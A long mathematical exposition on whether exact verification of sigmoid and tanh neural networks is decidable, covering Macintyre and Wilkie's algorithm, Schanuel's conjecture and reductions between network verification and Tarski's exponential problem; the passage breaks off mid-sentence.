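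Take the single equation e^x − 2 = 0 and the point x₀ = 0.7. With a₀ = 1 and a₁ = a₂ = 3, the first condition requires |e^0.7 − 2| to be less than 1/36, or about 0.028, and its actual value is about 0.014. The second condition concerns all points within 1/18 of 0.7. There e^x, which is both the first and the second derivative, lies between 1.9 and 2.2, so the second condition holds too. This proves that the equation has a solution between 0.64 and 0.76. (The solution is ln 2, about 0.693.)

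Every nonsingular solution passes the test for some choice of x₀, a₀, a₁ and a₂, so a search through all choices eventually finds it, and this argument does not assume any conjecture.

The test fails for (e^x − 2)² = 0, although the solution is the same. The left-hand side touches zero without crossing it, so its derivative there is zero and no value of a₀ satisfies the second condition. Numerical calculation would have to distinguish this equation from (e^x − 2)² + 10^(−1000) = 0, which has no solution. Verification queries regularly lead to such equations, because combining several equations into one produces a sum of squares, whose first derivatives are all zero wherever the sum is zero.

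Algebra solves the problem in this example. The test has already shown that e^x − 2 is zero somewhere, and (e^x − 2)² is a multiple of e^x − 2, so it is zero at the same point. Macintyre and Wilkie's algorithm searches for a similar argument for every equation.

### Where the conjecture comes in

Wilkie had proved that if g has a root, then at least one of its roots is a nonsingular solution of some system F of n exponential equations. For example, the equation x² + y² = 1 has a circle of solutions, but adding the equation x = 0 leaves only (0, 1) and (0, −1). The Newton test can prove that F has a solution near a given point. The procedure must still prove that g is exactly zero at that solution, which numerical calculation cannot do.

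Let a = (a₁, …, aₙ) be the solution, and consider the 2n numbers

a₁, …, aₙ, e^(a₁), …, e^(aₙ).

The 2n numbers a₁, …, aₙ, e^{a₁}, …, e^{aₙ} satisfy the n equations in F. Because a is a nonsingular solution, each equation removes one degree of freedom, so their transcendence degree is at most n. If a₁, …, aₙ are linearly independent over the rationals, Schanuel's conjecture implies that the degree is at least n, and therefore exactly n.

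This equality makes a finite proof possible. By a standard result in algebra, n polynomials p₁, …, pₙ are then enough to account for every polynomial relation between the 2n numbers, apart from one extra factor p₀ that is not zero at the solution. Since g is zero there, it satisfies an identity

p₀·g = b₁p₁ + … + bₙpₙ

for some polynomials b₁, …, bₙ. Jones and Servi, in *On the decidability of the real field with a generic power function*, write out this step for another function, following Macintyre and Wilkie's proof.

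The algorithm searches for such an identity together with a rational point near a solution. It checks the identity by multiplying out both sides, and it uses the Newton test to prove that p₁, …, pₙ are all zero at some point where p₀ is not. At that point the right-hand side is 0, so g must be 0. Neither check uses Schanuel's conjecture. If the conjecture is false, the 2n numbers might satisfy more than n independent relations. The argument that such an identity exists would then fail, and the search might never end.

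For (e^x − 2)², with y standing for e^x, we can take p₀ = 1 and p₁ = y − 2. The identity is (y − 2)² = (y − 2)·p₁.

If a₁, …, aₙ are linearly dependent, the algorithm guesses a linear relation and uses it to eliminate a variable. This happens in the running example, which asks whether σ(2x − 1) − σ(x) ≥ 0 for some x between 0 and 1. The only solution is x = 1, where both pre-activations equal 1. If the algorithm guesses z₁ = z₂, the two neurons have the same equation and therefore the same value, so the output is 0. The equation 2x − 1 = x gives x = 1, which lies in the input region. All conditions now follow by algebra, so the answer is "yes". A wrong guess cannot produce a false "yes", because any solution found after the substitution also solves the original equations.

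Servi notes that for equations in one variable, the search finds a solution whenever one exists, without any unproved assumption, because the n = 1 case of Schanuel's conjecture is a theorem.

### Replacing the exponential function

*Characterizing decidability in a quasianalytic setting* (2010) observes that Macintyre and Wilkie use the conjecture in only one place and need no other special property of e^x there. The same argument should therefore work for any function whose values are known to satisfy no unexpected polynomial equations, if model completeness also carries over.

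Jones and Servi found such a function, x^α, where α is a fixed real number that no formula of R_exp defines. This excludes numbers such as √2 and e, but almost every real number qualifies because there are only countably many formulas. For these α, Martin Bays, Jonathan Kirby and Wilkie had proved a statement like Schanuel's conjecture about numbers and their αth powers. Jones and Servi used it to prove that the theory of the real field with x^α is decidable if the algorithm can look up arbitrarily good rational approximations of α. They also constructed a suitable α whose approximations a computer can calculate, so the theory with that α is decidable without the lookups. Their α is highly artificial, and the result does not cover e^x.

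### The weak Schanuel conjecture

Macintyre and Wilkie also found a statement that is equivalent to the decidability of R_exp. They called it the weak Schanuel conjecture. Let f₁, …, fₙ and g be polynomials with integer coefficients in x₁, …, xₙ and e^(x₁), …, e^(xₙ). According to the conjecture, an algorithm can calculate from them a positive integer η such that, at every nonsingular solution of f₁ = … = fₙ = 0, either

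g = 0 or |g| > 1/η.

Such an η always exists because, by Khovanskii's theorem, the system has only finitely many nonsingular solutions, so |g| has a smallest nonzero value among them. The conjecture is that an algorithm can find a suitable η for every system.

Karimov and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two conjectures with the system e^x = 2, e^y = 3, e^z = 5, whose only solution is (ln 2, ln 3, ln 5). Schanuel's conjecture implies that no nonzero polynomial p with rational coefficients is zero at this point. The weak conjecture instead provides an η such that the value of p at this point is either zero or larger than 1/η in absolute value. A computer can then tell which is the case by calculating p(ln 2, ln 3, ln 5) precisely enough.

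Decidability implies the weak conjecture. Given an algorithm that decides every sentence of R_exp, we can run it for N = 1, 2, 3, ... on the sentence "at every nonsingular solution of the system, g = 0 or |g| > 1/N". This is a first-order sentence, and it is true once N is large enough. The first N that makes it true can serve as η.

For the converse, suppose that an algorithm calculates η, and we want to know whether g has a root. The search goes through all systems of n equations, calculates η for each, and uses the Newton test to look for a nonsingular solution at which |g| < 1/η. To include this inequality in the test, Servi adds the equation

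(1 − η²g²)·y² = 1,

which has a real solution y exactly when |g| < 1/η. If the test succeeds, g has to be exactly 0 at the solution, because η rules out every other value that small. If g does have a root, Wilkie's result provides a system that isolates one, and the search will reach it. All true existential sentences can be confirmed in this way, and the conversion of "no" into "yes" does the rest.

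Schanuel's conjecture for real numbers implies the weak conjecture, because it implies decidability. It is not known whether the converse holds. If e and ln 2 satisfied a polynomial equation, Schanuel's conjecture would be false, but R_exp could still be decidable by an algorithm that takes this equation into account. Karimov and colleagues point out that many computer science results that cite Schanuel's conjecture use only the decidability of R_exp, so the weak conjecture would be enough. Macintyre and Wilkie expected a proof of the weak conjecture to be out of reach as well.

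Servi proves that several other statements are equivalent to decidability. One is that an algorithm can compute, for every exponential equation that has a solution, a distance from the origin within which at least one solution lies. Another is that an algorithm can compute a bound on all nonsingular solutions of a system. The second statement implies the weak conjecture. Adding an unknown y and the equation y·g = 1 gives a larger system. A bound B on its nonsingular solutions also bounds |y| = 1/|g|, so |g| is at least 1/B at every nonsingular solution of the original system where g is not zero.

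For a network with bounded inputs, we can bound all the neuron values, as we saw when restricting the exponential, so we know where to search for them. The difficulty is that the output may come extremely close to the threshold without reaching it, which makes y = 1/g very large.

### Running time

The algorithm tries certificates one by one, so its running time depends on how many it tries before it finds a valid one. Schanuel's conjecture implies that a valid certificate exists, but it does not bound the degrees of the polynomials p₀, …, pₙ or the size of their coefficients. The proof therefore gives no explicit limit on the running time, even if the conjecture is true.

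Blind search is infeasible even for tiny networks. The running example has six variables and two exponentials. These eight quantities form 45 products of at most two factors, including the constant 1, which gives 3^45, or about 3 × 10^21, polynomials of degree at most 2 with coefficients −1, 0 or 1. A certificate contains several polynomials, so a practical program would have to derive candidates from the network's equations.

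Every sentence about the real field is also a sentence of R_exp, so lower bounds for the real field also apply to R_exp. Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved in 1974 that any algorithm for the first-order theory of the real numbers with addition alone takes at least exponential time on some sentences, so the same holds for R_exp. Deciding existential sentences of R_exp is at least as hard as every problem in ∃R. ∃R lies inside PSPACE, but no comparable upper bound is known for R_exp.

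Without any conjecture, Hankala, Hannula and colleagues (2024), in *Complexity of Neural Network Training and ETR*, could only limit how undecidable existential sentences of R_exp might be. If a sentence contains only strict inequalities, a true one has a solution in rational numbers, since small changes do not break a strict inequality. A search through the rational numbers will find it, so these sentences are semi-decidable. Equations are harder. Hankala and colleagues show that an exponential polynomial P has a root exactly when

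there is a distance d such that, for every ε > 0, some rational point within distance d of the origin has |P| < ε.

One can also restrict d and ε to rational numbers. The statement then has the pattern "there is, for all, there is", followed by a condition that a search can confirm. This puts the problem on the third level of the arithmetical hierarchy, which classifies problems by how many alternating quantifiers over whole or rational numbers it takes to state them. Semi-decidable problems, including the halting problem, are on the first level.

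It is unknown whether the problem is decidable, but it cannot be semi-decidable and undecidable at once, as the halting problem is. If a search could confirm every true existential sentence, Macintyre and Wilkie's conversion would allow it to refute every false one as well, and the whole theory of R_exp would be decidable.

### Effective o-minimality

Some facts about formulas of R_exp can be computed without assuming any conjecture. Alessandro Berarducci and Servi proved in 2004 that an algorithm can find, for every formula with one free variable, an upper bound on the number of intervals and points that make up the set it defines. As Servi explains, this also gives a computable list of axioms for R_exp that guarantee o-minimality. If the formula describes which inputs on a line lead to a forbidden output, the algorithm might show that they form at most 40 pieces, but not where the pieces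 are or whether there are any.

Gal Binyamini, Dmitry Novikov and co-authors have since looked for much smaller bounds. They study sharply o-minimal structures, in which the number of pieces grows only polynomially with the degree of the equations when the rest of the formula's shape is fixed. Their results cover the restricted exponential, so they apply to sigmoid networks with bounded inputs. These bounds, too, limit the number of pieces without determining whether any exist, so they don't solve Tarski's problem.

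### Has anyone implemented it?

Wilkie published an explicit description of the search for roots in 1999, but it is unclear whether anyone has implemented the whole procedure. Parts of it have been implemented. Newton-type tests are routine in numerical software, and Calcium searches for algebraic relations. Converting "for all" into "there exists" by going through proofs is much further from practical use.

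In 2023, Isac and colleagues knew of no algorithm guaranteed to halt with a correct answer on networks with smooth activations. Macintyre and Wilkie's procedure would be such an algorithm if Schanuel's conjecture were proved. According to *Characterizing decidability in a quasianalytic setting*, van den Dries has argued that decidability is the wrong question to ask about R_exp from a practical point of view.

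## Is verifying sigmoid networks as hard as Tarski's problem?

A solution to Tarski's problem would also give an exact verifier for sigmoid networks, because the networks can be translated into formulas. In 2023, Isac and colleagues proved the converse, that an exact verifier would solve Tarski's problem, for networks that may also use an unusual activation function called NLReLU. A calculation with the addition formula for tanh shows that NLReLU is unnecessary if the networks may contain ReLU neurons.

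### Logarithms from three activations

Isac and colleagues state in Theorem 1 that verifying networks with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU activations is decidable if and only if the theory of R_exp is decidable. NLReLU is the function τ(x) = ln(ReLU(x) + 1), which is 0 for negative x and grows like a logarithm for positive x.

For the converse, Isac and colleagues assume that an exact verifier exists and use it to decide existential sentences about e(x) = e^(1/(1+x²)), the function from Macintyre and Wilkie's proof. This is enough because an algorithm for these sentences would decide R_exp. Such sentences can multiply unknowns and apply e(x) to them. A verification query has only linear conditions and activation functions, so the proof uses logarithms to express both operations.

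A neuron computes σ(a) from a, but a query can also use it in reverse. If the specification requires σ(a) = x, then a has to be ln x − ln(1 − x). In the same way, requiring tanh(b) = x forces 2b to be ln(1 + x) − ln(1 − x). For x between 0 and 1, subtracting gives

a − 2b = ln x − ln(1 − x) − ln(1 + x) + ln(1 − x) = ln x − ln(1 + x).

Since τ(x) = ln(1 + x) for positive x, adding it leaves the logarithm alone:

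ln x = a − 2b + τ(x).

When x = ½, for example, a = 0, 2b = ln 3 and τ(x) = ln(3/2), so the total is ln ½. When x ≥ 1, the query needs only NLReLU, because τ(x − 1) = ln x.

Logarithms turn multiplication of positive numbers into addition, since w = uv exactly when ln w = ln u + ln v. Negative factors require splitting into cases by sign, and the product is 0 if either factor is 0. The equation y = e(x) means (1 + x²)·ln y = 1, which takes one logarithm and two multiplications. Replacing every product and every e(x) in this way turns an existential sentence about e(x) into a verification query.

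### What the proof assumes

NLReLU is far less common than sigmoid or tanh, and a verifier for ordinary sigmoid networks need not support it. The theorem therefore leaves open whether such a verifier could exist even if R_exp is undecidable. Isac and colleagues planned to remove NLReLU from the theorem by combining a decision procedure for the real field with one for sigmoid and tanh. The Nelson–Oppen method, the standard way to combine two procedures, does not apply directly because it requires theories with no common symbols, and these two share addition and order. Bollig still stated the theorem with NLReLU in 2026, and no later version without it seems to have appeared.

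The proof also uses specifications that compare inputs with outputs. In the condition σ(a) = x, both a and x are inputs of the network. Many query formats describe the input region and the output region separately, so they cannot express this condition directly. Wurm points out that two ReLU neurons can replace a neuron that leaves its input unchanged, since x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). The network can therefore pass x to the output layer, and the condition σ(a) = x can be part of the output region.

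Specifications may also contain "and", "or" and "not". Isac and colleagues prove in a second theorem that these can be built into the network, so that the query is only whether a single output can be at least 0. For "and", they combine two outputs u and v into −ReLU(−u) − ReLU(−v), which is at least 0 exactly when both u and v are. For "not", they add an input ε between 0 and 1 and replace u ≥ 0 with −ε − u ≥ 0. Some positive ε satisfies this exactly when u is negative.

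Their construction fails if "or" is written with "not" and "and", as the proof assumes. "u ≥ 0 or v ≥ 0" then becomes

ReLU(ε + u) + ReLU(ε + v) − ε ≥ 0,

and u = v = −½ satisfies this with ε = 1, although both numbers are negative. One can repair the proof by applying "not" only to single inequalities and using u + ReLU(v − u), the larger of the two numbers, for "or".

Finally, the queries in the proof of Theorem 1 have unbounded inputs, because the number a with σ(a) = x goes to −∞ as x approaches 0. Most practical queries restrict every input to a bounded interval, and Theorem 1 does not show that these bounded queries are as hard as Tarski's problem.

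### Wurm's classification by activation

Without NLReLU, the published lower bounds are weaker. Wurm (2023), in *Complexity of Reachability Problems in Neural Networks*, classified exact verification by activation function:

- for piecewise linear functions with rational coefficients that are not linear, it is NP-complete;
- for every nonlinear polynomial, it is ∃R-complete;
- for the exponential function and various sigmoidal functions, it is ∃R-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in ∃R.

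Verification is hard for e^x because e^a·e^(−a) = 1, so two neurons with inputs a and −a output a number and its reciprocal. A query can build multiplication from reciprocals.

Every problem in ∃R is decidable, so ∃R-hardness alone does not show that a problem is undecidable. For sigmoidal functions, verification could still be as easy as deciding existential sentences about the real field, or there might be no algorithm for it. Wurm later remarked that with activations similar to e^x, the problem "might become hard for Tarskis exponential problem", but did not prove it.

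### Inversion with tanh

The argument in the rest of this part and the next is an original, unpublished calculation that no referee has checked. It uses tanh where Isac and colleagues use NLReLU.

By the addition formula for tanh,

tanh(a + b) = (tanh a + tanh b)/(1 + tanh a·tanh b).

Suppose that tanh b = 4/5, which happens exactly when b = ln 3. The numerator is then tanh a + 4/5, and the denominator is 1 + (4/5)·tanh a. Multiplying the denominator by 5/4 gives 5/4 + tanh a, which exceeds the numerator by 5/4 − 4/5 = 9/20. Therefore

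tanh(a + b) = 5/4 − (9/20)/(1 + (4/5)·tanh a).

The right-hand side contains the inverse of a linear expression in tanh a, and the left-hand side is the value of another neuron. So the two neurons' values satisfy an inversion equation, even though the network only adds a and b.

This is useful because inversion and addition are enough for ∃ℝ-hardness. In *The Art Gallery Problem is ∃ℝ-complete* (2017), Abrahamsen, Adamaszek and Miltzow introduced ETR-INV, the problem of deciding whether a list of equations, each of the form x = 1, x + y = z or x·y = 1, has a solution with every variable between ½ and 2. They proved that ETR-INV is ∃ℝ-complete.

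To write ETR-INV as a tanh query, give each variable x an input a and set

x = 2 + (8/5)·tanh a.

As tanh a runs from −15/16 to 0, x runs from ½ to 2. Since 1 + (4/5)·tanh a is then x/2, the formula above becomes

1/x = 25/18 − (10/9)·tanh(a + b).

(For x = 1, tanh a is −5/8 and tanh(a + b) is 7/20, so the right-hand side is 25/18 − 7/18 = 1.) The equation x·y = 1 can therefore be replaced by setting y equal to this expression, which is linear in the network's hidden values. The equations x = 1 and x + y = z are linear too, and the condition tanh b = 4/5 fixes b at ln 3. The weights stay rational even though ln 3 is irrational, because b is an input whose value is set by the query.

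A small instance is the pair of equations x + x = y and x·y = 1, whose only solution in the allowed range is x = 1/√2 and y = √2. The network has inputs a for x, a′ for y, and b. Its four hidden neurons compute tanh a, tanh a′, tanh b and tanh(a + b), and the linear conditions define the output region. Only the input a ≈ −1.121, a′ ≈ −0.384, b = ln 3 ≈ 1.099 satisfies them. An exact verifier must answer "yes" here even though only this input produces an output in the region.

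In general, n variables and m inversions need n + 1 inputs and at most n + m + 1 tanh neurons in one hidden layer. All inputs can lie between −2 and 2, and the input and output regions stay separate. Exact verification is therefore ∃R-hard for tanh and sigmoid networks with one hidden layer, since tanh(z) = 2σ(2z) − 1. According to *Dynamic Toolbox for ETRINV* (2019), the variables of ETR-INV can be restricted to an arbitrarily small range. The tanh network's inputs can then lie in a correspondingly small box, without larger weights.

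These queries are still decidable. Replacing e^(2a) and e^(2b) with positive unknowns A and B turns tanh(a + b) into (AB − 1)/(AB + 1), which can be written in the language of the real field. A query can be as hard as Tarski's problem only if the same number appears both inside an exponential and in an algebraic equation.

### From inversion to the exponential function

Products of bounded numbers require only inversion. For s between −½ and ½,

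½·(1/(1 − s) + 1/(1 + s)) = 1/(1 − s²).

A query can therefore invert 1 − s and 1 + s, take the average, invert that and subtract the result from 1 to obtain s². Every number that it inverts lies between ½ and 2. For s = ½, the inverses are 2 and 2/3, their average is 4/3, and 1 − ¾ = ¼. Two squares then give a product, because

uv = ((u + v)/2)² − ((u − v)/2)².

If u or v is larger than ½ in absolute value but has a known bound, the query first divides it by a constant.

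The exponential function on the interval from 0 to 1 takes one more inversion:

e^u = 2/(1 − tanh(u/2)) − 1.

This follows from tanh(u/2) = (e^u − 1)/(e^u + 1), and the denominator lies between ½ and 1. Unlike in the ETR-INV query, u is now both the argument of a tanh neuron and a number that other equations use, so the network has to pass u on unchanged, which two ReLU neurons can do. The same method works for every intermediate number. The query makes the number an extra input instead of computing it in one layer and using it in the next. Two ReLU neurons pass it to the output, and linear conditions on the outputs force it to have the right value. A single hidden layer of tanh and ReLU neurons is therefore enough. By contrast, Isac and colleagues report that Ivanov and colleagues proved verification decidable for sigmoid networks with one hidden layer, which shows how much the ReLU neurons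 add to the difficulty.

So far all numbers are bounded, but the variables in a sentence about e(x) can be any real numbers. Every real x is a quotient p/q with p² + q² = 1 and q > 0. For x = 3/4, for example, p = 3/5 and q = 4/5. This choice makes e(x) simple, because

1/(1 + x²) = q²/(q² + p²) = q², so e(x) = e^(q²),

and q² lies between 0 and 1. If three numbers are p₁/q₁, p₂/q₂ and p₃/q₃, one can rewrite the basic equations without quotients:

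- "the first plus the second is the third" becomes p₁q₂q₃ + p₂q₁q₃ = p₃q₁q₂;
- "the first times the second is the third" becomes p₁p₂q₃ = p₃q₁q₂;
- "the second is e of the first" becomes p₂ = q₂·e^(q₁²).

Giving every intermediate result its own variable reduces an existential sentence about e(x) to a list of equations that involve only bounded products and exponentials. The whole list can therefore be written as a query for a network with tanh and ReLU neurons.

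The only strict inequality left is q > 0. If the verifier accepts strict inequalities, a single call decides whether the sentence is true. Otherwise, we replace q > 0 by q ≥ 1/N and call the verifier for N = 1, 2, 3, .... A true sentence has a solution in which every q is positive, so the verifier answers "yes" for some N. If the sentence is false, the series of calls never ends, so we run a second series in parallel for the existential form of its negation, as in Macintyre and Wilkie's procedure.

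An exact verifier for networks that combine ReLU neurons with either tanh or sigmoid neurons would therefore decide the theory of e(x), and so the theory of R_exp. Every query in the second version restricts inputs to a bounded box and uses only "at most" or "at least" conditions, as robustness checks usually do. Conversely, a decision procedure for R_exp would answer all these queries. If the calculation is correct, exact verification of such networks is decidable if and only if the answer to Tarski's question is yes.

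The argument does not settle the case of layered networks that contain only tanh or only sigmoid neurons and have separate input and output regions. A tanh neuron distorts every number it passes on, so u and tanh(u/2) can no longer be compared at the output. Connections that skip a layer would make this comparison possible again without ReLU. If y reaches a second-layer neuron directly, that neuron can compute tanh(tanh(x) − y), which is 0 exactly when y = tanh(x).

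### Training a sigmoid network

Hankala and colleagues proved an equivalence for training, rather than verification, that does not require NLReLU. The training problem is to decide whether some choice of weights and biases makes a network with a given architecture fit given data within a given error. For networks with sigmoid and identity neurons, this problem is equivalent under polynomial-time reductions to deciding existential sentences of R_exp. An algorithm for those sentences would also decide the full theory, so exact training of these networks is decidable if and only if R_exp is.

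Multiplication is easy to express in this setting because the weights are unknown. Two connections in sequence with weights w and y multiply a signal by wy, the product of two unknowns. In verification both weights are fixed rational numbers, so the network multiplies unknowns only by constants.

The reduction stores each variable as the weight of one connection, so feeding 1 into that connection produces the variable's value. To enforce x·y = −1, Hankala and colleagues place another trainable weight w after the connection with weight y, and add two training examples:

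- one example feeds 1 into the connection with weight x and another 1 directly into the connection with weight w, and its target is x + w = 0;
- the other example feeds 1 into the connection with weight y, from which the signal continues through w, and its target is y·w = 1.

The first target forces w = −x, and the second then gives −x·y = 1. Encoding an equation x + σ(y) = 0 requires only a sigmoid neuron after the connection with weight y and a target of 0. Addition, multiplication and the sigmoid are enough to define the exponential, since e^x = σ(x)/(1 − σ(x)).

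Training is ∃R-complete even without sigmoid neurons. Schaefer and colleagues credit the first such proof to Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow, who used two-layer networks with identity activations. Miltzow and four others extended the result to fully connected ReLU networks with two inputs and two outputs. Wurm attributes the difficulty to the products of weights and neuron values, not to minimizing the error. Verification with unknown weights stays ∃R-complete even if each weight is restricted to a narrow interval.

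Hankala and colleagues' proof uses an artificial network in which only selected weights are trainable, the other weights are fixed at 1, and all biases are 0. They leave open whether the result holds for fully connected networks in which every weight and bias is trainable, or for networks whose neurons all use the same activation. Their reduction also proves that training is undecidable when sine replaces the sigmoid.

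The reduction also requires a total error of exactly 0. If the error only has to be strictly below a threshold, training is semi-decidable, for the same reason that existential sentences with only strict inequalities are.

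## Which sigmoid networks can be verified exactly without any conjecture?

An algorithm can verify every network with one hidden layer of sigmoid or tanh neurons and rational weights and biases, as long as the query restricts the inputs and the outputs separately. The proof uses only one fact about exponentials, the transcendence of e. Other algorithms that need no conjecture can verify networks with a single sigmoid neuron and any number of ReLU neurons.

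### The theorem of Ivanov and colleagues

Ivanov and colleagues proved the first theorem of this kind in 2018. It covers a network with one layer of sigmoid neurons followed by a linear layer. Each input xⱼ lies in an interval from αⱼ to βⱼ, and the condition on the outputs can be any formula of the real field.

In such a query, the inputs appear only inside exponentials, apart from their interval bounds. Ivanov and colleagues therefore replace each input xⱼ with a new variable, e^(−xⱼ/d₀), where d₀ is the product of the denominators of all first-layer weights. Each neuron's exponential is then a product of integer powers of these variables and a constant that comes from the bias. For negative powers, they add a second variable, the reciprocal of the first. Because the exponential function is monotonic, an interval for xⱼ becomes an interval for the new variable.

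The result is a sentence of the real field only if that field's language can express the remaining constants. The theorem therefore assumes that e^b is rational for every hidden bias b, and that e^(αⱼ/d₀) and e^(βⱼ/d₀) are rational for every input. This excludes almost all ordinary queries. By the Hermite–Lindemann theorem, e^q is irrational for every rational q except 0, so a bias can be ln 2 but not ½, and no input interval can end at 1. The version published in 2019 also requires the network's parameters to be rational, so every hidden bias must be 0.

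Ivanov and colleagues call the assumption mild because arbitrarily small changes to the weights are enough to satisfy it. In a boundary case, though, a small change can reverse the answer. In the running example, the question is whether f(x) = σ(2x − 1) − σ(x) is at least 0 for some x between 0 and 1. Changing the bias from −1 to −ln(87/32), which is about −1.0002, moves the point where f is zero from x = 1 to just outside the input region, so the answer changes from "yes" to "no".

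### Allowing any rational bias

We can avoid assuming Schanuel's conjecture by treating the transcendental constant as an unknown until the last step. *On the Existential Theory of the Reals Enriched with Integer Powers* uses this idea to remove the conjecture from a theorem about stochastic games. The theorem concerns whether a player's risk exceeds a threshold, and the formula for each game contains a single transcendental constant, such as e^(−1/2). Nobody seems to have published the same argument for networks, but it takes only four steps.

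Let D be a common denominator of the weights and biases in the sigmoid layer. Let t = e^(1/D), and for each input xⱼ, let uⱼ = e^(xⱼ/D).

1. Rewrite the neurons. Each pre-activation has the form z = (A₁x₁ + … + Aₙxₙ + B)/D with integers Aⱼ and B, so e^z = u₁^(A₁)·…·uₙ^(Aₙ)·t^B. The neuron's equation (e^z + 1)·y = e^z becomes a polynomial equation once we multiply away any negative exponents.
2. Rewrite the input region. After multiplication by a constant, each linear inequality has integer coefficients: C₁x₁ + … + Cₙxₙ ≤ E. Dividing by D and applying the exponential function to both sides gives u₁^(C₁)·…·uₙ^(Cₙ) ≤ t^E. Since each xⱼ can be any real number, each uⱼ can be any positive number.
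3. Replace t by a variable T. The query is now a formula of the real field with T as its only free variable. Tarski's algorithm eliminates all the quantifiers and leaves a combination of conditions p(T) = 0 and p(T) > 0, where each p is a polynomial with integer coefficients.
4. Put t back. As with a single fixed input, the transcendence of t means that only the zero polynomial gives p(t) = 0, and enough digits reveal the sign of any other p(t).

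The procedure always halts, and its answer is correct in boundary cases too. Step 3 handles equalities by algebra, so step 4 never has to confirm one numerically.

### The running example

The running example has integer weights and biases, so D = 1, u = e^x and t = e. The first neuron has the value u²/(u² + t) and the second u/(u + 1). Subtracting them gives

f(x) = u(u − t)/((u² + t)(u + 1)).

Since u and the denominator are positive, f(x) has the same sign as u − t. The input region 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 becomes 1 ≤ u ≤ t. With T in place of t, the query is

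∃u (1 ≤ u and u ≤ T and u ≥ T).

The last two conditions force u = T, so the quantifier disappears and the condition T ≥ 1 remains. Since e is greater than 1, the answer is "yes". The only solution is u = e, so the largest output on the interval is 0, and the network reaches it only at x = 1.

Suppose instead that an output of exactly 0 is allowed and only positive outputs are forbidden. The last condition becomes u > T, which contradicts u ≤ T for every T, so the answer is "no".

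### How far the proof extends

The proof also works for tanh, which reduces to the sigmoid, and for properties that involve several copies of a network. For example, we can ask whether two inputs whose coordinates differ by at most ε can receive different classes. The condition xⱼ − xⱼ′ ≤ ε is linear, so step 2 turns it into an inequality between powers of uⱼ, uⱼ′ and t.

ReLU layers can come before the sigmoid layer because, for each combination of active and inactive ReLU neurons, the pre-activations of the sigmoid neurons and the conditions for that combination are linear in the inputs. ReLU layers can also come after the sigmoid layer, since they can be defined in the real field. A ReLU network that ends in softmax can also be verified exactly without any conjecture if the query concerns its probabilities.

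However, every path from the inputs to the outputs must pass through the sigmoid layer. A ReLU neuron in the same layer as the sigmoid neurons could carry an input past them unchanged. If the tanh calculation for mixed layers is correct, networks with such layers are as hard to verify as Tarski's problem.

The biases can also be irrational algebraic numbers. These produce several constants instead of one, but by the Lindemann–Weierstrass theorem we can choose the constants to be algebraically independent, so step 4 still works.

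Ivanov and colleagues argue that allowing only one hidden layer is not very limiting, because such networks can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region. This helps someone who is free to choose the network, but a proof about an approximation does not exactly verify a deeper network that already exists. The theorem covers neither of their own case studies, a controller for an underpowered car and one for a quadrotor, because both controllers have two hidden layers.

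### Degrees in the thousands

The exponents in the polynomials grow with D. If the weights have three decimals, D is usually 1,000, and an input with the weight 2.417 contributes the factor u^2417. A neuron with 100 such inputs produces a monomial of total degree over 200,000. Trained weights are usually 32-bit floating-point numbers, which are multiples of 2^(−24) between ½ and 1, so D is typically 17 million or more. (The product d₀ in the original proof is far larger. For 100 weights with denominator 1,000, it is 10^300.)

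We can avoid high degrees by adding variables for intermediate powers. Eleven squarings produce u², u⁴ and so on up to u^2048, and five multiplications combine some of these powers with u to give u^2417. Every equation then has a low degree, but the best general algorithms for eliminating existential quantifiers take time exponential in the number of variables.

*On the Existential Theory of the Reals Enriched with Integer Powers* gives an exponential-time algorithm for the games in this way, and the same steps give one for sigmoid networks with one hidden layer. To keep the constant the same for all networks, we use e as the parameter and make t an unknown with t > 0 and t^D = e. Step 4 then requires finding the sign of p(e) for polynomials p that may be extremely large.

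Number theorists have proved a lower bound on |p(e)|, called a transcendence measure. If p has degree d and coefficients of absolute value at most h, then |p(e)| is at least e^(−s), where s grows roughly like d²·ln h. The algorithm can therefore compute in advance how many digits it needs. The weak Schanuel conjecture would provide a similar guarantee for all systems of exponential equations, but polynomials in e alone don't require it.

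Macintyre and Wilkie's procedure gives no bound, so an exponential bound is much better. It is still far too large for practical networks, and a fast algorithm for every query is unlikely because the one-layer problem is ∃R-hard.

### What a second layer changes

The substitution works because the inputs appear only inside exponentials, so replacing e^x with u everywhere eliminates x. It fails when we add a second sigmoid layer. Suppose the first layer computes y = u/(u + 1) and the second computes σ(y). The formula now contains both y and e^y. If we set v = e^y and eliminate y, we get v = e^(u/(u+1)), which still contains an exponential.

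Step 4 might never end even when the query is only about the value of a single sigmoid neuron at the output. For example, a threshold of 2/3 introduces ln 2 alongside e^(1/D), as it does with a fixed input.

A specification that compares inputs with outputs causes the same difficulty as a second layer. For example, substituting u = e^x turns σ(x) ≥ x into u/(u + 1) ≥ x, which still contains x. This proof therefore doesn't cover either case, but an algorithm may still exist, and another method settles some of these cases.

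### One variable in the exponent

*Deciding polynomial-exponential problems* (Achatz, McCallum and Weispfenning, 2008) gives a decision procedure for sentences that contain polynomials and e^x. All quantifiers must be at the front, with x bound by the outermost one, and only x can occur in an exponent. Unlike in the one-layer proof, x can also occur outside the exponential.

This class includes the verification queries for every network with exactly one sigmoid neuron, regardless of where that neuron is and how many ReLU neurons the network has. We make the sigmoid neuron's pre-activation z the outermost variable. Its output is e^z/(e^z + 1), and we can express everything else over the real field, including a specification that links inputs to outputs. A network with several sigmoid neurons also qualifies if their pre-activations are all rational multiples of the same number. The running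 example does not qualify, because 2x − 1 and x are not multiples of each other.

The approach resembles cylindrical algebraic decomposition, a standard method for the real field. It divides space into finitely many cells in which no polynomial changes sign, then tests one point in each. McCallum and Weispfenning (2006), in *Deciding polynomial-transcendental problems*, call their variant "cylindrical analytic decomposition". In outline, we treat e^z as a separate variable w and eliminate the inner quantifiers, which leaves polynomial conditions on z and w. Setting w = e^z turns each polynomial p(z, w) into a function p(z, e^z) of z alone. The signs of these functions stay constant between consecutive roots, so we only need to test each root and one point in each interval.

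To do this exactly, an algorithm has to determine when two functions share a root. Suppose p and q have no common factor and are both zero at (z, e^z). Then p and q have only finitely many common zeros, all with algebraic coordinates. By the Hermite–Lindemann theorem, z and e^z are both algebraic only when z = 0. So the functions share no roots except possibly 0, which the algorithm can check by evaluating p and q at (0, 1). A similar argument, applied to an irreducible p and the derivative of p(z, e^z), shows that multiple roots can occur only at 0. The function changes sign at every other root, which a numerical calculation can detect.

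Approximate verifiers often replace the sigmoid by linear bounds, and the correctness of such a bound is a sentence of this kind. Take the claim that σ(x) ≤ ½ + x/4 for all x ≥ 0. Multiplying out the denominators gives

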